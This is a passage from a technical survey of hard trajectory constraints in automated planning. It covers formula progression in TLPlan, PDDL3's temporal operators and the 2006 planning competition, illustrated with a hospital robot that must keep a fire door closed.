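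According to *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, building the automaton takes exponentially less computation than for LTLf because formulas can be read backward. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) translates problems with pure-past goals into ordinary planning problems with only a polynomial increase in size. Anyone whose requirement is written in terms of the future must first restate it in terms of the past, which is easy for "sometime-before" but may be hard for a long formula.

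### When a planner can abandon a partial plan

Many planners build a plan forward from the initial state, one action at a time. If the trajectory so far violates a safety property, every extension of that plan violates it too, so the planner can discard them all without losing a valid plan. If ten actions are possible in every state, rejecting *open door* as the first action eliminates a billion sequences of ten actions. The planner can't discard a partial plan just because a "sometime" constraint is still unsatisfied, since the next action may satisfy it.

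A partial plan can also be impossible to complete even when it could still satisfy each constraint separately. Alpern and Schneider prove that if there are at least two possible states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, so constraints that never rule out a partial plan individually can do so together. Bauer and Haslum give an example in PDDL3. One constraint requires that whenever *p* holds, ¬*p* holds then or later, and the other requires the same with *p* and ¬*p* exchanged. A plan can satisfy either one, but no plan can satisfy both, because the last state would have to contain both *p* and ¬*p*. A planner that checks only for violations of safety constraints would keep searching. To detect the conflict, it has to examine the constraints together, for instance by formula progression, which rewrites them after each state into what the remaining states must satisfy.

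### Why doing nothing is safe

The empty plan has the trajectory ⟨*s*₀⟩, which is a prefix of every other plan's trajectory, so if any plan satisfies a safety property, the empty plan does too. A planner given only safety constraints can thus return the empty plan or, if that plan violates them, report that no plan satisfies them. Only a goal or another liveness property can require it to act. In *Session 9 Liveness*, Lamport makes the same observation about mutual exclusion, the rule that no two processes may be in a critical section of their code at once. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section trivially satisfies the rule.

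Closure under prefixes also means that someone can halt the robot after any action without violating the constraint, as long as the plan has satisfied it up to then. Halting can violate other constraints. For example, if the robot has to close the door after opening it, halting it between those actions leaves the door open.

A robot can violate a safety property by waiting, even if ending the plan would not violate it. For example, Alpern and Schneider classify as safety the property that the value of a variable *x* differs in any two successive states. A trajectory with only one state satisfies this property, but a robot that waits for one step with *x* unchanged violates it. Constraints without "next" avoid this problem, because repeating a state does not affect them. These include "always", "at-most-once" and "sometime-before", so a robot that satisfies them at the start can stand still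 indefinitely without violating them.

Once its plan ends, a robot can maintain safety by staying idle only while nothing else changes the world. If a nurse opens the fire door, □door-closed fails even though the robot has not moved. If smoke is spreading and the rule is that no patient may be in a smoke-filled room, the robot may have to act to prevent a violation.

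## Checking temporal formulas during the search for a plan

Formula progression lets a planner detect violations before the plan is complete. After each state, it rewrites the temporal formula into a formula that the remaining states must satisfy. Bacchus and Kabanza built this method into their planner TLPlan, which uses it both for temporal goals and for advice about where to search.

TLPlan searches forward from the initial state, trying every action whose preconditions hold, so every state along an unfinished plan is fully specified, unlike in a partial-order planner. TLPlan labels each state it reaches with a formula that the trajectory from that state onward must satisfy. The initial state's label is the formula the user supplied.

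### Rewriting the formula

Progress(*f*, *s*) is the formula that the trajectory must satisfy from the next state on, if it is to satisfy *f* from state *s* on.

| Formula *f* | Progress(*f*, *s*) |
|---|---|
| no temporal operator | TRUE if *f* holds in *s*, otherwise FALSE |
| ¬*g* | ¬Progress(*g*, *s*) |
| *g* ∧ *h* | Progress(*g*, *s*) ∧ Progress(*h*, *s*) |
| *g* ∨ *h* | Progress(*g*, *s*) ∨ Progress(*h*, *s*) |
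| ○*g* | *g* |
| □*g* | Progress(*g*, *s*) ∧ □*g* |
| ◇*g* | Progress(*g*, *s*) ∨ ◇*g* |
| *g* U *h* | Progress(*h*, *s*) ∨ (Progress(*g*, *s*) ∧ (*g* U *h*)) |

Each rule separates a requirement about the present state from one about the future. "Always *g*" requires *g* now and "always *g*" again from the next state. "*g* until *h*" requires either that *h* holds now, or that *g* holds now and the whole formula still applies from the next state. For "every door" or "some door", the planner writes out one instance per door, so it needs a finite list of doors. Progressing the don't-disturb formula through the initial state leaves one "always" formula for each instance that held there.

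The planner simplifies formulas as it progresses them. TRUE ∧ *f* becomes *f*, and FALSE ∧ *f* becomes FALSE, so once one part of a conjunction is FALSE, the planner does not need to progress the rest.

Bacchus and Kabanza prove that a trajectory satisfies *f* from a state *s* on if and only if it satisfies Progress(*f*, *s*) from the next state on. They prove this rule by rule, assuming the result for the shorter formulas inside *f*. For "always", □*g* holds from *s* on exactly when *g* holds from *s* on and □*g* holds from the next state on. By assumption, *g* holds from *s* on exactly when Progress(*g*, *s*) holds from the next state on, which gives the rule in the table. Since no trajectory satisfies FALSE, the result implies that if a label becomes FALSE, no continuation of the plan can satisfy the user's formula.

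### The fire door and the yard

The hospital's requirement can be written as one formula,

φ = □door-closed ∧ ◇□at-ward.

TLPlan treats the last state of a plan as repeating forever, so ◇□at-ward means that the plan ends with the robot in the ward. The table shows the labels along both routes.

| Route | State | Label on arrival | After progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | *s*₀: depot, closed | φ | φ |
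| fire door | *s*₁: depot, **open** | φ | **FALSE** |
| yard | *s*₁: loading bay, closed | φ | φ |
| yard | *s*₂: yard, closed | φ | φ |
| yard | *s*₃: side entrance, closed | φ | φ |
| yard | *s*₄: ward, closed | φ | the plan is complete |

In *s*₀ the door is closed, so □door-closed progresses to TRUE ∧ □door-closed, which simplifies to □door-closed. The robot is not in the ward, so □at-ward progresses to FALSE and ◇□at-ward progresses to FALSE ∨ ◇□at-ward, which simplifies to ◇□at-ward. The label therefore stays the same as long as the door is closed and the robot is outside the ward.

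Opening the fire door leads to a state in which □door-closed progresses to FALSE ∧ □door-closed, so the whole label becomes FALSE. The planner discards the state without generating its successors. This eliminates both the two-action plan and the three-action plan in which the robot closes the door behind it, since both pass through the discarded state.

Other formulas create new obligations on the way. Suppose the rule is only that an open door must be closed in the very next state, □(door-open → ○door-closed). While the door is closed, the label does not change. When the robot opens it, the label becomes

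door-closed ∧ □(door-open → ○door-closed),

which requires the door to be closed in the state that follows. If the robot goes through instead, the door is still open, and the label becomes FALSE one state later than it did for "always closed".

### Deciding when to stop

The planner can use progression to decide when to abandon a partial plan, but usually not to decide when a plan is complete. For example, the label □door-closed never becomes TRUE, however long the door has been closed, because the next action might open it. TLPlan therefore needs a separate test of whether the formula would be satisfied if the plan ended now.

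This test, called Idle, evaluates the label as if the present state repeated forever. In that case, "next *g*", "always *g*" and "eventually *g*" are each true exactly when *g* is, and "*g* until *h*" is true exactly when *h* is. So the planner can remove the temporal operators, keep only the right-hand side of each "until", and check the result in the present state. For φ this leaves door-closed ∧ at-ward. The test fails in the yard, because the robot is not yet in the ward, and succeeds in *s*₄.

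Under LTLf, nothing follows the last state, so the planner needs a slightly different test. In *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) progress each formula twice, once as if more states will follow and once as if the current state is the last.

The version of TLPlan that Bacchus and Kabanza published in 2000 does not use Idle. It takes an ordinary final-state goal and a separate temporal formula as advice. In each state, it checks the goal before progressing the formula, and returns the plan if the goal holds. Suppose a single action takes the robot through the fire door into the ward and leaves the door open. Given the goal {at-ward} and the formula □door-closed, this version would return that one-action plan, because it never progresses the formula through the last state. This is harmless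 if the formula is advice, since the plan reaches the goal, but it makes the algorithm, as written, unsuitable for enforcing a safety constraint. The Idle test rejects the plan because it applies to the whole formula in the last state.

### Why a state is not enough

Planners that search forward usually store the states they have reached to avoid exploring them twice. With a temporal formula, they must also store each state's label. Suppose the robot must also inspect the yard before it ends up back in the depot. It moves to the loading bay, to the yard and back to the loading bay. The state is the same on both visits to the loading bay, but the label contains ◇at-yard on the first visit and no longer does on the second. A planner that compared only states would discard the second visit as a repetition, and with it every plan that carries out the inspection. The nodes of the search are therefore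 pairs of a state and a formula. If two partial plans lead to the same pair, the same continuations complete both, so the planner can drop one.

The progression theorem and the Idle test together show that the method is correct. If a plan ends in state *sₙ* with label φₙ, its trajectory satisfies the user's formula exactly when φₙ is true of *sₙ* repeated forever, which is what Idle checks. So every plan the planner returns satisfies the formula. Conversely, if some plan satisfies the formula, no label along it can become FALSE, so a search that tries all shorter plans before longer ones will eventually find that plan or another that works.

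Both results apply only to plans that end. Suppose a robot must go to the ward after each visit to the depot, and to the depot after each visit to the ward. Once it has started from the depot, only an endless patrol satisfies the goal. Kabanza and Thiébaux point out in *Search Control in Planning for Temporally Extended Goals* (2005) that TLPlan returns failure for such goals.

### Tests in the robot building

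Bacchus and Kabanza devised a test case for temporal goals set in a small building with four rooms and two stretches of corridor. A robot can move between connected places, open and close doors, and pick up or release one object at a time. Kabanza and Thiébaux used a health-care version of this building to measure how much advice helps the search. TLPlan normally uses no advice when the goal is temporal, so they extended it to accept advice for such goals and compared the two versions. The advice covered when to close doors and when to pick up or put down objects.

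| Goal | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| get one object into a certain room | plan of 2,448 steps after 5.88 s | plan of 6 actions after 0.04 s |
| deliver three objects, one after another | out of memory after 163 s | plan after 0.11 s |
| find a patient, take her to the bathroom, then get her coffee, and pass on a message if the robot meets the nurse while looking for her | out of memory after 192 s | plan after 0.93 s |

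For goals like the first, with one to ten objects in the building, advice improved performance by one to two orders of magnitude, and the gain increased with problem size. Without advice, the extended planner also failed on all but the smallest problems, so the gain came from the advice, not from the other changes to the program.

The 2,448-step plan satisfied the formula because the formula did not require the robot to be quick. Baier and McIlraith argue in *Planning with Propositional Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search* (2006) that TLPlan's pruning by progression works well for safety goals but less well for goals that require something to happen, and this plan illustrates their criticism. They instead translated temporal goals into ordinary ones and used planners that estimate the distance to the goal. Their *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic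 Search* (2006) reports that this approach outperformed TLPlan, often by orders of magnitude.

### Advice and requirements

The formula □door-closed can serve two different purposes. An engineer might add it as advice, believing that plans through the fire door are usually a waste of time. Or the hospital might add it to the goal because it does not want the door opened. TLPlan progresses the formula in the same way and discards the same partial plans in both cases, even though a goal specifies which plans the user wants and advice guides the search. Kabanza and Thiébaux call advice and goals "fundamentally different in nature".

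The difference matters when the side entrance is locked and the only way to the ward is through the fire door. If the formula is advice, it makes the planner discard a plan that the user would have accepted, so the engineer should withdraw the formula and search again. If it belongs to the goal, the planner is right to discard the plan, and withdrawing the formula would defeat the hospital's purpose. The engineer can't tell from the formula alone which response is right, so whoever maintains the model has to record what each formula is for.

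When a formula is used as advice, TLPlan is guaranteed to find a plan for a solvable problem only if the underlying search is complete and at least one plan satisfies the advice. Bacchus and Kabanza rely on the user to meet the second condition by writing rules that exclude only redundant plans. A formula in the goal doesn't need this second condition, because a sequence of actions that violates the formula does not count as a plan.

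Good advice usually depends on what the goal is. "Do not put the package down" is sensible in the corridor and absurd in the ward where the package belongs. Bacchus and Kabanza therefore add an operator, GOAL(*f*), which is true if *f* holds in every state that satisfies the goal. If the goal is {at-ward}, GOAL(at-ward) is true. GOAL(door-closed) and GOAL(door-open) are both false, since the goal leaves the door's position open. Kabanza and Thiébaux use the operator in a rule for carrying things, which in simplified notation is

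□ ∀*x*, *y* (GOAL(in(*x*, *y*)) ∧ holding(*x*) → (holding(*x*) U in(robot, *y*))).

If the goal requires object *x* to be in room *y*, a robot holding *x* must not release it until *x* is in *y*. An engineer can write this rule once and use it for every delivery.

GOAL refers only to a fixed set of final states, so it does not work for temporal goals, and TLPlan switches off advice that uses GOAL when the goal is temporal. Otherwise, the planner could miss valid plans. For example, one of the stock rules for the robot building is to keep open doors open unless the goal requires otherwise, which saves the robot from closing doors that it will need again. Suppose a porter has left the fire door open, the final-state goal is {at-ward}, and a temporal formula requires that an open door be closed sooner or later. GOAL(door-closed) is false because the description of the final states does not require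 the door to be closed. The stock rule therefore forbids the robot from closing the door even though the temporal formula requires it. The planner then finds no plan, although the robot could satisfy both the goal and the formula by going through the door and closing it.

Kabanza and Thiébaux avoid the restriction by deriving a sequence of intermediate goals from the temporal formula and applying the advice to whichever goal the planner is pursuing. They reused existing rules for ordinary goals and found no conflicts, which they attribute to the rules being conservative. They also warn that there is no guarantee of avoiding conflicts, and that advice can prevent the planner from finding any plan.

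For ordinary goals, advice was very effective. At the 2002 planning competition, TLPlan solved all 894 problems it attempted, out of 904 available to planners with hand-written rules, and won the prize for best performance in that group. Long and Fox (2011), in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, also report that TALplanner, which is based on similar ideas, solved all 610 it attempted. LPG, the most successful planner without such rules, solved 372 of 428. Long and Fox caution that nobody can tell how much of a result like TLPlan's is due to the planner and how much to the people who wrote its rules. The competition tested advice, not safety constraints, so it provides evidence that progression can speed up a search but little evidence of how hard it is to plan under rules that the hospital insists on.

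TALplanner came out of a project on unmanned aircraft at Linköping University in Sweden, which needed a planner that was fast and could reason about how long actions take. Its developers first imitated TLPlan's progression, but later replaced it with a method that simplifies the formulas for each type of action and then evaluates them directly on the states of the unfinished plan.

### Labels that grow

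Progression is cheap for a single step, taking time proportional to the length of the label if the formula has no quantifiers. The label itself may get longer, however. Suppose the robot must always be able to look forward to another visit to its charger, □◇at-charger. Each state away from the charger adds a copy of ◇at-charger, so after two such states the label is

◇at-charger ∧ ◇at-charger ∧ □◇at-charger.

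The four simplifications that Bacchus and Kabanza list remove only TRUE and FALSE, so the copies remain. Besides using up memory, the copies can make the search run forever. A robot that moves back and forth between two rooms keeps returning to the same states, but the label is longer each time, so the planner treats each visit as a new pair. Removing duplicates solves the problem for this formula.

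One step can double the length of a label, and Bauer and Haslum note that labels can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Winkler and colleagues found that their implementation rarely came near this limit. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) proves that the automaton for a progressed formula is never larger than the automaton for the original, so progression can lengthen the label but does not make the remaining requirement more complex. With suitable simplification, a formula can produce only finitely many different labels, although the number may be doubly exponential in the formula's length.

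### Contradictions that progression misses

Suppose someone asks for the door to be always closed and also to be open at some point:

□door-closed ∧ ◇door-open.

No trajectory can keep the door always closed and also eventually open it, but the planner does not detect this contradiction. In a state with the door closed, the "always" part progresses to itself, and so does the "eventually" part, since the door may still open later. The label stays the same and the search continues. In a state with the door open, the label becomes FALSE. The planner therefore explores every state that the robot can reach with the door closed, and stops only when it runs out of new pairs of state and label. This happens soon in a hospital with five places but may take impossibly long in a large model.

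Progression misses the contradiction because it checks each part of the formula against one state at a time, without checking whether the parts are compatible. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) states that progression would recognise every formula that is already certain to hold or fail only if the simplification step turned every tautology into TRUE and every contradiction into FALSE. That amounts to deciding satisfiability in temporal logic, which is PSPACE-complete and so probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Bacchus and Kabanza left this step out for speed.

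One compromise is to test the formula once, before planning starts. Bauer and Haslum point out that the computation this test needs depends only on the formula, so it may be practical even when the planning problem is large. It would reveal the contradiction about the door immediately.

Winkler and colleagues go further and test whether the formula is still satisfiable after every step of progression. They study monitoring, in which a program checks whether a running system has violated a formula or is bound to, but a planner could use the same test. In one experiment, they monitored records of business processes against long lists of rules, with a limit of three minutes for each of 3,637 cases. Progression with satisfiability tests finished 3,535 cases. The usual method, which builds an automaton for the whole formula in advance, finished only 2,621, mostly because it ran out of time while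 building the automaton. Where both methods finished, the automaton was generally faster. Satisfiability tests took up 62 per cent of the progression method's running time on average. For formulas known to express safety properties, the monitor can omit the test for unavoidable violations, since every violation is final.

Even a perfect satisfiability test checks only the formula, not the available actions. "Always, the door is closed, and eventually the robot is in the ward" is satisfiable even when the side entrance is locked and the robot cannot comply. Bacchus and Kabanza describe a similar case in which an early action uses up something that the plan needs later and cannot replace. The label does not reflect the loss, so unless the user adds a formula that forbids the wasteful action, the planner has to search the branch to find that it contains no valid plan.

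## Hard trajectory constraints in PDDL3 and the 2006 planning competition

TLPlan and TALplanner each used its own notation for temporal formulas, so nobody could give several planners the same constrained problem and compare the results. PDDL3 provided a common notation. Gerevini and Long designed it in 2005 for the fifth International Planning Competition, held in 2006.

Gerevini and Long added trajectory constraints to PDDL mainly out of concern for plan quality. Earlier competitions had emphasized how quickly planners found plans, and in problems without numbers PDDL could measure a plan only by its size. The user decides whether each trajectory constraint is hard or a preference, which a plan may violate with a penalty.

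### Rules that are not physical limits

A planning problem in PDDL consists of a domain file, which describes the actions and serves many problems, and a problem file, which gives one initial state and one goal. Hard constraints can go in either file. Gerevini and Long allow them in the domain file because every valid plan must respect certain safety or operating conditions, such as laws and operating procedures, "that are not physical limitations."

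The fire door rule is of this kind. The robot can open the door, and the action *open door* correctly describes the result. Without constraints, an engineer could enforce the rule by deleting that action, but the model would then be wrong about what the robot can do. A constraint specifies what the robot is permitted to do without changing the actions. If the hospital changes its rule, the engineer only has to change one line.

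The planner treats a constraint in either the domain file or the problem file as an addition to the goal. The only difference is that the grammar in *BNF Grammar of PDDL3.0* (Gerevini, Haslum and colleagues) allows preferences only among the constraints in the problem file, so a trajectory constraint in the domain file is always hard.

As with TLPlan, a reader cannot tell from the formula alone whether it is a requirement or search guidance. ICAPS lists both uses for hard constraints, and Gerevini and Long also suggest adding constraints to keep a planner away from unpromising plans.

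### The ten operators

PDDL3 attaches a time to each state. A plan produces the trajectory

⟨(*S*₀, 0), (*S*₁, *t*₁), …, (*S*ₙ, *t*ₙ)⟩,

where *S*ᵢ is the state that results from the happening at time *t*ᵢ. In earlier versions of PDDL, a plan was valid if its last state satisfied the goal. In PDDL3, the whole trajectory has to satisfy the goal and the constraints.

The table defines the operators, where φ and ψ are conditions on a single state. The examples use a plan of three instantaneous actions, in which the robot opens the fire door at minute 1, goes through it at minute 3 and closes it at minute 4.

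| Constraint | Satisfied if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `at end φ` | φ holds in *S*ₙ | `(at end (door-closed))` is true |
| `always φ` | φ holds in every *S*ᵢ, from *S*₀ to *S*ₙ | `(always (door-closed))` is false |
| `sometime φ` | φ holds in at least one *S*ᵢ | `(sometime (at-ward))` is true |
| `at-most-once φ` | whenever φ holds in *S*ᵢ, there is a *j* ≥ *i* such that φ holds from *S*ᵢ through *S*ⱼ and in no state after *S*ⱼ | `(at-most-once (door-open))` is true |
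| `sometime-before φ ψ` | whenever φ holds in *S*ᵢ, ψ holds in some *S*ⱼ with *j* < *i* | `(sometime-before (at-ward) (door-open))` is true |
| `sometime-after φ ψ` | whenever φ holds in *S*ᵢ, ψ holds in some *S*ⱼ with *j* ≥ *i* | `(sometime-after (door-open) (door-closed))` is true |
| `within t φ` | φ holds in some *S*ᵢ with *t*ᵢ ≤ *t* | `(within 2 (at-ward))` is false |
| `always-within t φ ψ` | whenever φ holds in *S*ᵢ, ψ holds in some *S*ⱼ with *j* ≥ *i* and *t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ ≤ *t* | `(always-within 2 (door-open) (door-closed))` is false |
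| `hold-during t₁ t₂ φ` | φ holds from time *t*₁ up to, but not including, *t*₂ | `(hold-during 0 1 (door-closed))` is true |
| `hold-after t φ` | φ holds after time *t* | `(hold-after 4 (door-closed))` is true |

A goal condition without an operator means "at end". In ordinary temporal logic, it would apply to the first state, but Gerevini and Long chose "at end" so that existing goals would keep their meaning.

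"Sometime-before" and "sometime-after" treat simultaneous events differently. If a single happening gives the robot permission to enter the ward and also puts it there, the plan violates "sometime-before", which requires the permission to hold in an earlier state. "Sometime-after" allows both conditions to become true in the same state.

Gerevini and Long define the last two operators, `hold-during` and `hold-after`, as abbreviations. Both use an existing PDDL feature that lets a problem file make a fact true or false at a set time, whatever the robot does. For `hold-during`, the file makes a dummy fact *d* true at *t*₁ and false at *t*₂, and the constraint is `(always (imply (d) φ))`. For `hold-after`, *d* becomes true at *t* and stays true, and they give the constraint as `(sometime-after (d) φ)`.

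This second translation is weaker than their description, which requires φ to be true after time *t*. Since *d* is still true in the last state, φ has to hold there, and if it does, every earlier state with *d* is also followed by a state with φ. The translation therefore requires φ only at the end of a plan that runs past *t*. If a door must stay closed after visiting hours, for example, a robot could open it an hour later and close it before the plan ends without breaking the translated rule. The pattern used for `hold-during`, `(always (imply (d) φ))`, would express the stricter rule.

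### Fire doors, fragile blocks and rovers

The hospital's rule fits on one line of the domain file:

```
(:constraints (always (door-closed)))
```

A problem file can add requirements for a particular delivery, for example that the robot pass through the yard and reach the ward within four happenings:

```
(:goal (at-ward))
(:constraints (and (sometime (at-yard))
                   (within 4 (at-ward))))
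```

The route through the yard satisfies all of this if the fire door is closed at the start.

A don't-disturb constraint would also allow for a door that a porter has left open, but PDDL3.0 has no direct way to write one. The formula of Bacchus and Kabanza, "if *C*(*x*) holds now, then it always holds", has an "if" outside the "always". The grammar allows only "and" and "forall" outside an operator. An engineer can get the same effect with an extra fact, `was-closed`, which the initial state lists for every door that is closed at the start and which no action changes:

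```
(:constraints
  (forall (?d - door)
    (always (imply (was-closed ?d) (closed ?d)))))
```

One of Gerevini and Long's own examples comes from the blocks world, a standard test problem in which a gripper stacks blocks on a table. The rule is that nothing may ever be on top of a fragile block:

```
(:constraints
  (always (forall (?b - block)
    (imply (fragile ?b) (clear ?b)))))
```

The code uses `implies`, but the keyword in the grammar is `imply`. The effect of this code depends on what `clear` means in the domain file. In a common version of the blocks world, lifting a block makes `clear` false for that block, because the gripper can't put anything on it while holding it. In that version, the constraint also forbids lifting a fragile block, which the English rule allows. Stating directly that no block is ever on a fragile one avoids this.

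The order of `forall` and the operator makes no difference with `always`, but it does with `sometime`. The constraint `(sometime (forall (?b - block) (on-table ?b)))` requires a state in which all the blocks are on the table together. With `forall` outside `sometime`, each block has to be on the table at some point, but not necessarily at the same time as the others.

Their example with planetary rovers is closer to a maintenance goal in the sense of repair. Whenever a rover's energy is below 5, it must be at the recharging point within 10 time units:

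```
(:constraints
  (forall (?r - rover)
    (always-within 10 (< (energy ?r) 5)
                      (at ?r recharging-point))))
```

Gerevini and Long also give a stricter version, which requires every rover's energy to stay above 5 in every state. The `always-within` version allows low energy as long as the rover reaches the recharging point in time, but it doesn't require the rover to recharge. A rover that visits the point every 10 time units without ever recharging satisfies the constraint.

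### "At most once" means one interval

`at-most-once` limits how often a condition becomes true, but not how long it stays true. The plan that opens the fire door, goes through and closes it satisfies `(at-most-once (door-open))`, although the door is open in two successive states. Opening the door again would break the constraint.

An interval that is already under way at the start also counts. Gerevini and Long write "each truck should visit each city at most once" as

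```
(forall (?t - truck ?c - city) (at-most-once (at ?t ?c)))
```

which means that a truck can never return to the city where it started.

The formula □(φ → (φ U □¬φ)), which their 2005 report gives as an equivalent, does not match the definition, because its "until" requires φ to be false by the end of the plan. The formula and the definition can disagree only on plans that end with φ true, such as the one that leaves the fire door open. Repeating the last state forever does not remove the disagreement, because the door is open in every copy.

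Gerevini and Long's explanation in words supports the definition, because they describe a condition that becomes true, stays true for several states and then "(possibly)" becomes false. The formula would also make their truck example almost useless. A truck that ends its journey in a city is still there in the last state, so the formula would count a violation whatever route the planner chose. If every location is a city, no plan could comply. Using weak until, which they define in the same report and use in their formula for `sometime-before`, would make the formula agree with the definition.

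The 2006 texts avoid the error by omitting the formula. *Fifth International Planning Competition* (Gerevini, Bonet and Givan, 2006) reprints the definition and the explanation with "(possibly)", and refers to the 2005 report for ways of writing the operators with "until". *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long) does the same. For `at-most-once`, the grammar accompanying the organisers' 2009 article gives only the syntax.

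At least one planner, MIPS-BDD, used the formula. In the 2006 booklet, its author, Stefan Edelkamp, translates `at-most-once` with the same strong "until". MIPS-BDD competed on problems where the constraints were preferences, so the translation probably wrongly penalized plans that ended with the condition true. With a hard constraint, it would discard valid plans.

Another of the 2005 equivalences is between `always-within t φ ψ` and "always, if φ then within *t* ψ". It is correct only if the inner deadline runs from the moment when φ holds, but the definition of `within` counts the deadline from the start of the plan. If a fire door opens at minute 30 and must close within 2 minutes, that definition puts the deadline at minute 2, before the door opens.

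### What the language leaves out

Users of PDDL3.0 cannot nest operators, so they have only the combinations built into operators such as `sometime-after` and `always-within`. Gerevini and Long had found that many interesting goals do not need more, and the competing teams had limited time to extend their planners. They suggest several additions for later versions, including an operator that would require a truck arriving at a depot to stay until someone has loaded it. The same operator would close the gap in the rover rule by keeping the rover at the recharging point until it has recharged.

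Gerevini and Long left out "next" because it works badly when several things happen at once. Suppose one robot opens the fire door and, a moment later, a second robot in another wing picks up a tray. Picking up the tray produces the next state, so a rule that the door be closed in the next state fails because of an unrelated action. PDDL plans also run in real time, so the next state may come a second or an hour later. They acknowledge that "next" is useful for search advice in TLPlan and TALplanner, but they wanted a language for describing plan quality and consider `always-within` more realistic for that purpose.

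For plans without explicit times, PDDL3 measures the `always-within` deadline in happenings, so the constraint only partly solves the problem. The constraint `(always-within 2 (door-open) (door-closed))` permits the robot to open the door, go through and close it. If the second robot picks up its tray in a separate happening while the door is open, the door closes three happenings after it opened, and the plan is no longer valid.

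PDDL3.0 constraints also refer only to states, not to actions. Gerevini and Long see value in constraints on which actions appear in a plan, but did not include them. An engineer can often record the action as a fact instead. If every *open door* action makes `door-used` true, `(always (not (door-used)))` forbids the action, even in a model where the door was open from the start. An action's precondition cannot contain a trajectory operator either, so a rule such as "enter the ward only after disinfection" needs either a `sometime-before` constraint or a fact that records the disinfection.

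### The 2006 competition

The fifth competition had one part for problems with chance or uncertainty and one for deterministic problems, where PDDL3 was the language. The deterministic part ranked planners that guarantee optimal plans separately from satisficing planners, which look for good plans without such a guarantee. It used seven domains in 36 variants, with 978 problems altogether, according to Gerevini, in *5th International Planning Competition*. The variants fell into six categories:

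| Category | Time or numbers | Constraints and goals |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional | no | ordinary goals |
| Metric-time | yes | ordinary goals |
| Simple preferences | mostly no | preferences about the final state |
| Qualitative preferences | no | preferences about the trajectory |
| Constraints | yes | hard trajectory constraints |
| Complex preferences | yes | preferences about the final state or trajectory |

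The 2006 competition's Constraints category, the only one dedicated to hard trajectory constraints, combined them with time. In plain classical problems like the fire door, trajectory constraints appeared only as preferences. A planner could therefore do badly in the Constraints category because it had trouble with durations and deadlines, even if it handled "always" well.

ICAPS's *PDDL3 TimeConstraints Track* lists four domains in this category, with 100 problems, about a tenth of the total.

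| Domain | Problems | Task | Hard constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP (travelling purchaser problem) | 30 | buy goods at markets and take them to depots by truck | at most one truck at a market at a time; use every truck; deliver goods within a set time after loading |
| Storage | 30 | move crates into depots with hoists | lift each crate at most once; store no incompatible crates in adjacent areas; limit a hoist's time outside |
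| Trucks | 20 | deliver packages from trucks with restricted loading space | delivery deadlines |
| Pipesworld | 20 | send petroleum products through pipelines | deadlines for the goals; further deadlines that start when some condition becomes true |

Few of these constraints concern safety in the everyday sense. The rule about incompatible crates probably comes closest. The booklet calls one condition in Storage a safety condition, but it requires all hoists to be inside a depot in the final state, so an ordinary goal could express it. In Trucks, teams could choose an equivalent version in which the organisers had replaced the deadline constraints with facts that change at set times, so a planner could succeed there without supporting trajectory constraints.

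Twelve planners competed, and five handled features of PDDL3. The descriptions in the booklet explain why fewer were suited to this category:

- YochanPS handled only preferences about final states and preconditions.
- HPlan-P, an extension of TLPlan, could enforce hard constraints, but its team entered it for qualitative preferences.
- MIPS-BDD did not yet support actions with durations or numbers.
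- MIPS-XXL and SGPlan5 supported both trajectory constraints and time.

MIPS-XXL translated each constraint into an automaton that ran alongside the plan, then searched for a plan that left every automaton in an accepting state. If the search in main memory did not finish in time, it switched to a breadth-first search that stored states on disk.

SGPlan5 divided a problem into one subproblem for each part of the goal, solved these separately and then repaired the conflicts between them. For each state, it made a rough plan for the remaining steps and discarded the state if the estimated time exceeded a deadline or the rough plan broke a constraint.

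This method is less reliable than formula progression, which rejects a state only when every continuation breaks the formula. SGPlan5 added up the costs of the subgoals as if no action could help with more than one, so its estimates could be too high. It might then discard a state from which the robot could still meet the deadline. SGPlan5 used this method because it made the search faster, even though it could miss some valid plans.

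A planner can take shortcuts without returning invalid plans if a separate program checks its plans. Gerevini and Long intended to extend the validator from earlier competitions to do this. They expected that checking trajectory constraints would not complicate the validator's simulation of a plan, because it already computes every state.

Each planner had 30 minutes of processor time. ICAPS's *Results, Evaluation and Awards of the Deterministic Part of IPC-5* explains that the organisers ranked satisficing planners in each domain by the number of problems solved and the quality of the plans, with speed as a secondary criterion. In the Constraints category, SGPlan5 won all three first places awarded, MIPS-XXL took all three second places, and no other planner placed. SGPlan5 also won the overall prize for satisficing planners, and MIPS-XXL received an award for its performance on constraints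 and on two kinds of preferences.

These places show which planner did better, but not how well either handled hard constraints. ICAPS plots the results for each problem and notes that, in TPP, Pipesworld and Storage, no planner solved any problem missing from the plots. It includes no such note for Trucks, which suggests that at least one planner solved each of the 20 problems there. Trucks was also the domain where teams could avoid trajectory constraints.

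The organisers, Gerevini, Haslum and colleagues (2009), published their full analysis three years later in *Deterministic planning in the fifth international planning competition*. They report significant progress in the field but say that strong constraints still required research, as did finding high-quality plans in domains with time and numbers and in domains with preferences. The Constraints category combined hard constraints with the problem of planning well with time and numbers.

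Later competitions did little to measure progress on hard trajectory constraints. The 2008 competition had a track for soft goals, in which planners weighed the value of each goal against the cost of reaching it, but none for trajectory constraints. The classical tracks in later years did not use them either.

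## Translating trajectory constraints into ordinary planning problems

PDDL3 gave planners a common notation for trajectory constraints, but few planners supported it. Compilation makes that support unnecessary by rewriting a problem with trajectory constraints into an equivalent problem without them, which an ordinary planner can solve. When someone builds a faster planner, users can immediately apply it to constrained problems. Bonassi and colleagues note that a planner with built-in support can adapt its search to the constraints but lacks this modularity.

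Compilation also lets planners use heuristics on constrained problems. Heuristics are estimates of the distance to the goal, and they guide the fastest planners. A common estimate comes from a simplified problem in which actions never make a fact false. TLPlan has no such estimate for a temporal formula, because the formula is not a set of facts to reach. A compiler adds facts that record how far the plan has complied with the formula and puts them in the goal, so the heuristic can take them into account.

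### Turning the formula into an automaton

Baier and McIlraith translate the formula into a finite automaton. For `(at-most-once (door-open))`, four internal states are enough:

```
NEVER --open--> FIRST --closed--> OVER --open--> BROKEN
stays while     stays while       stays while    stays
closed          open              closed         forever
```

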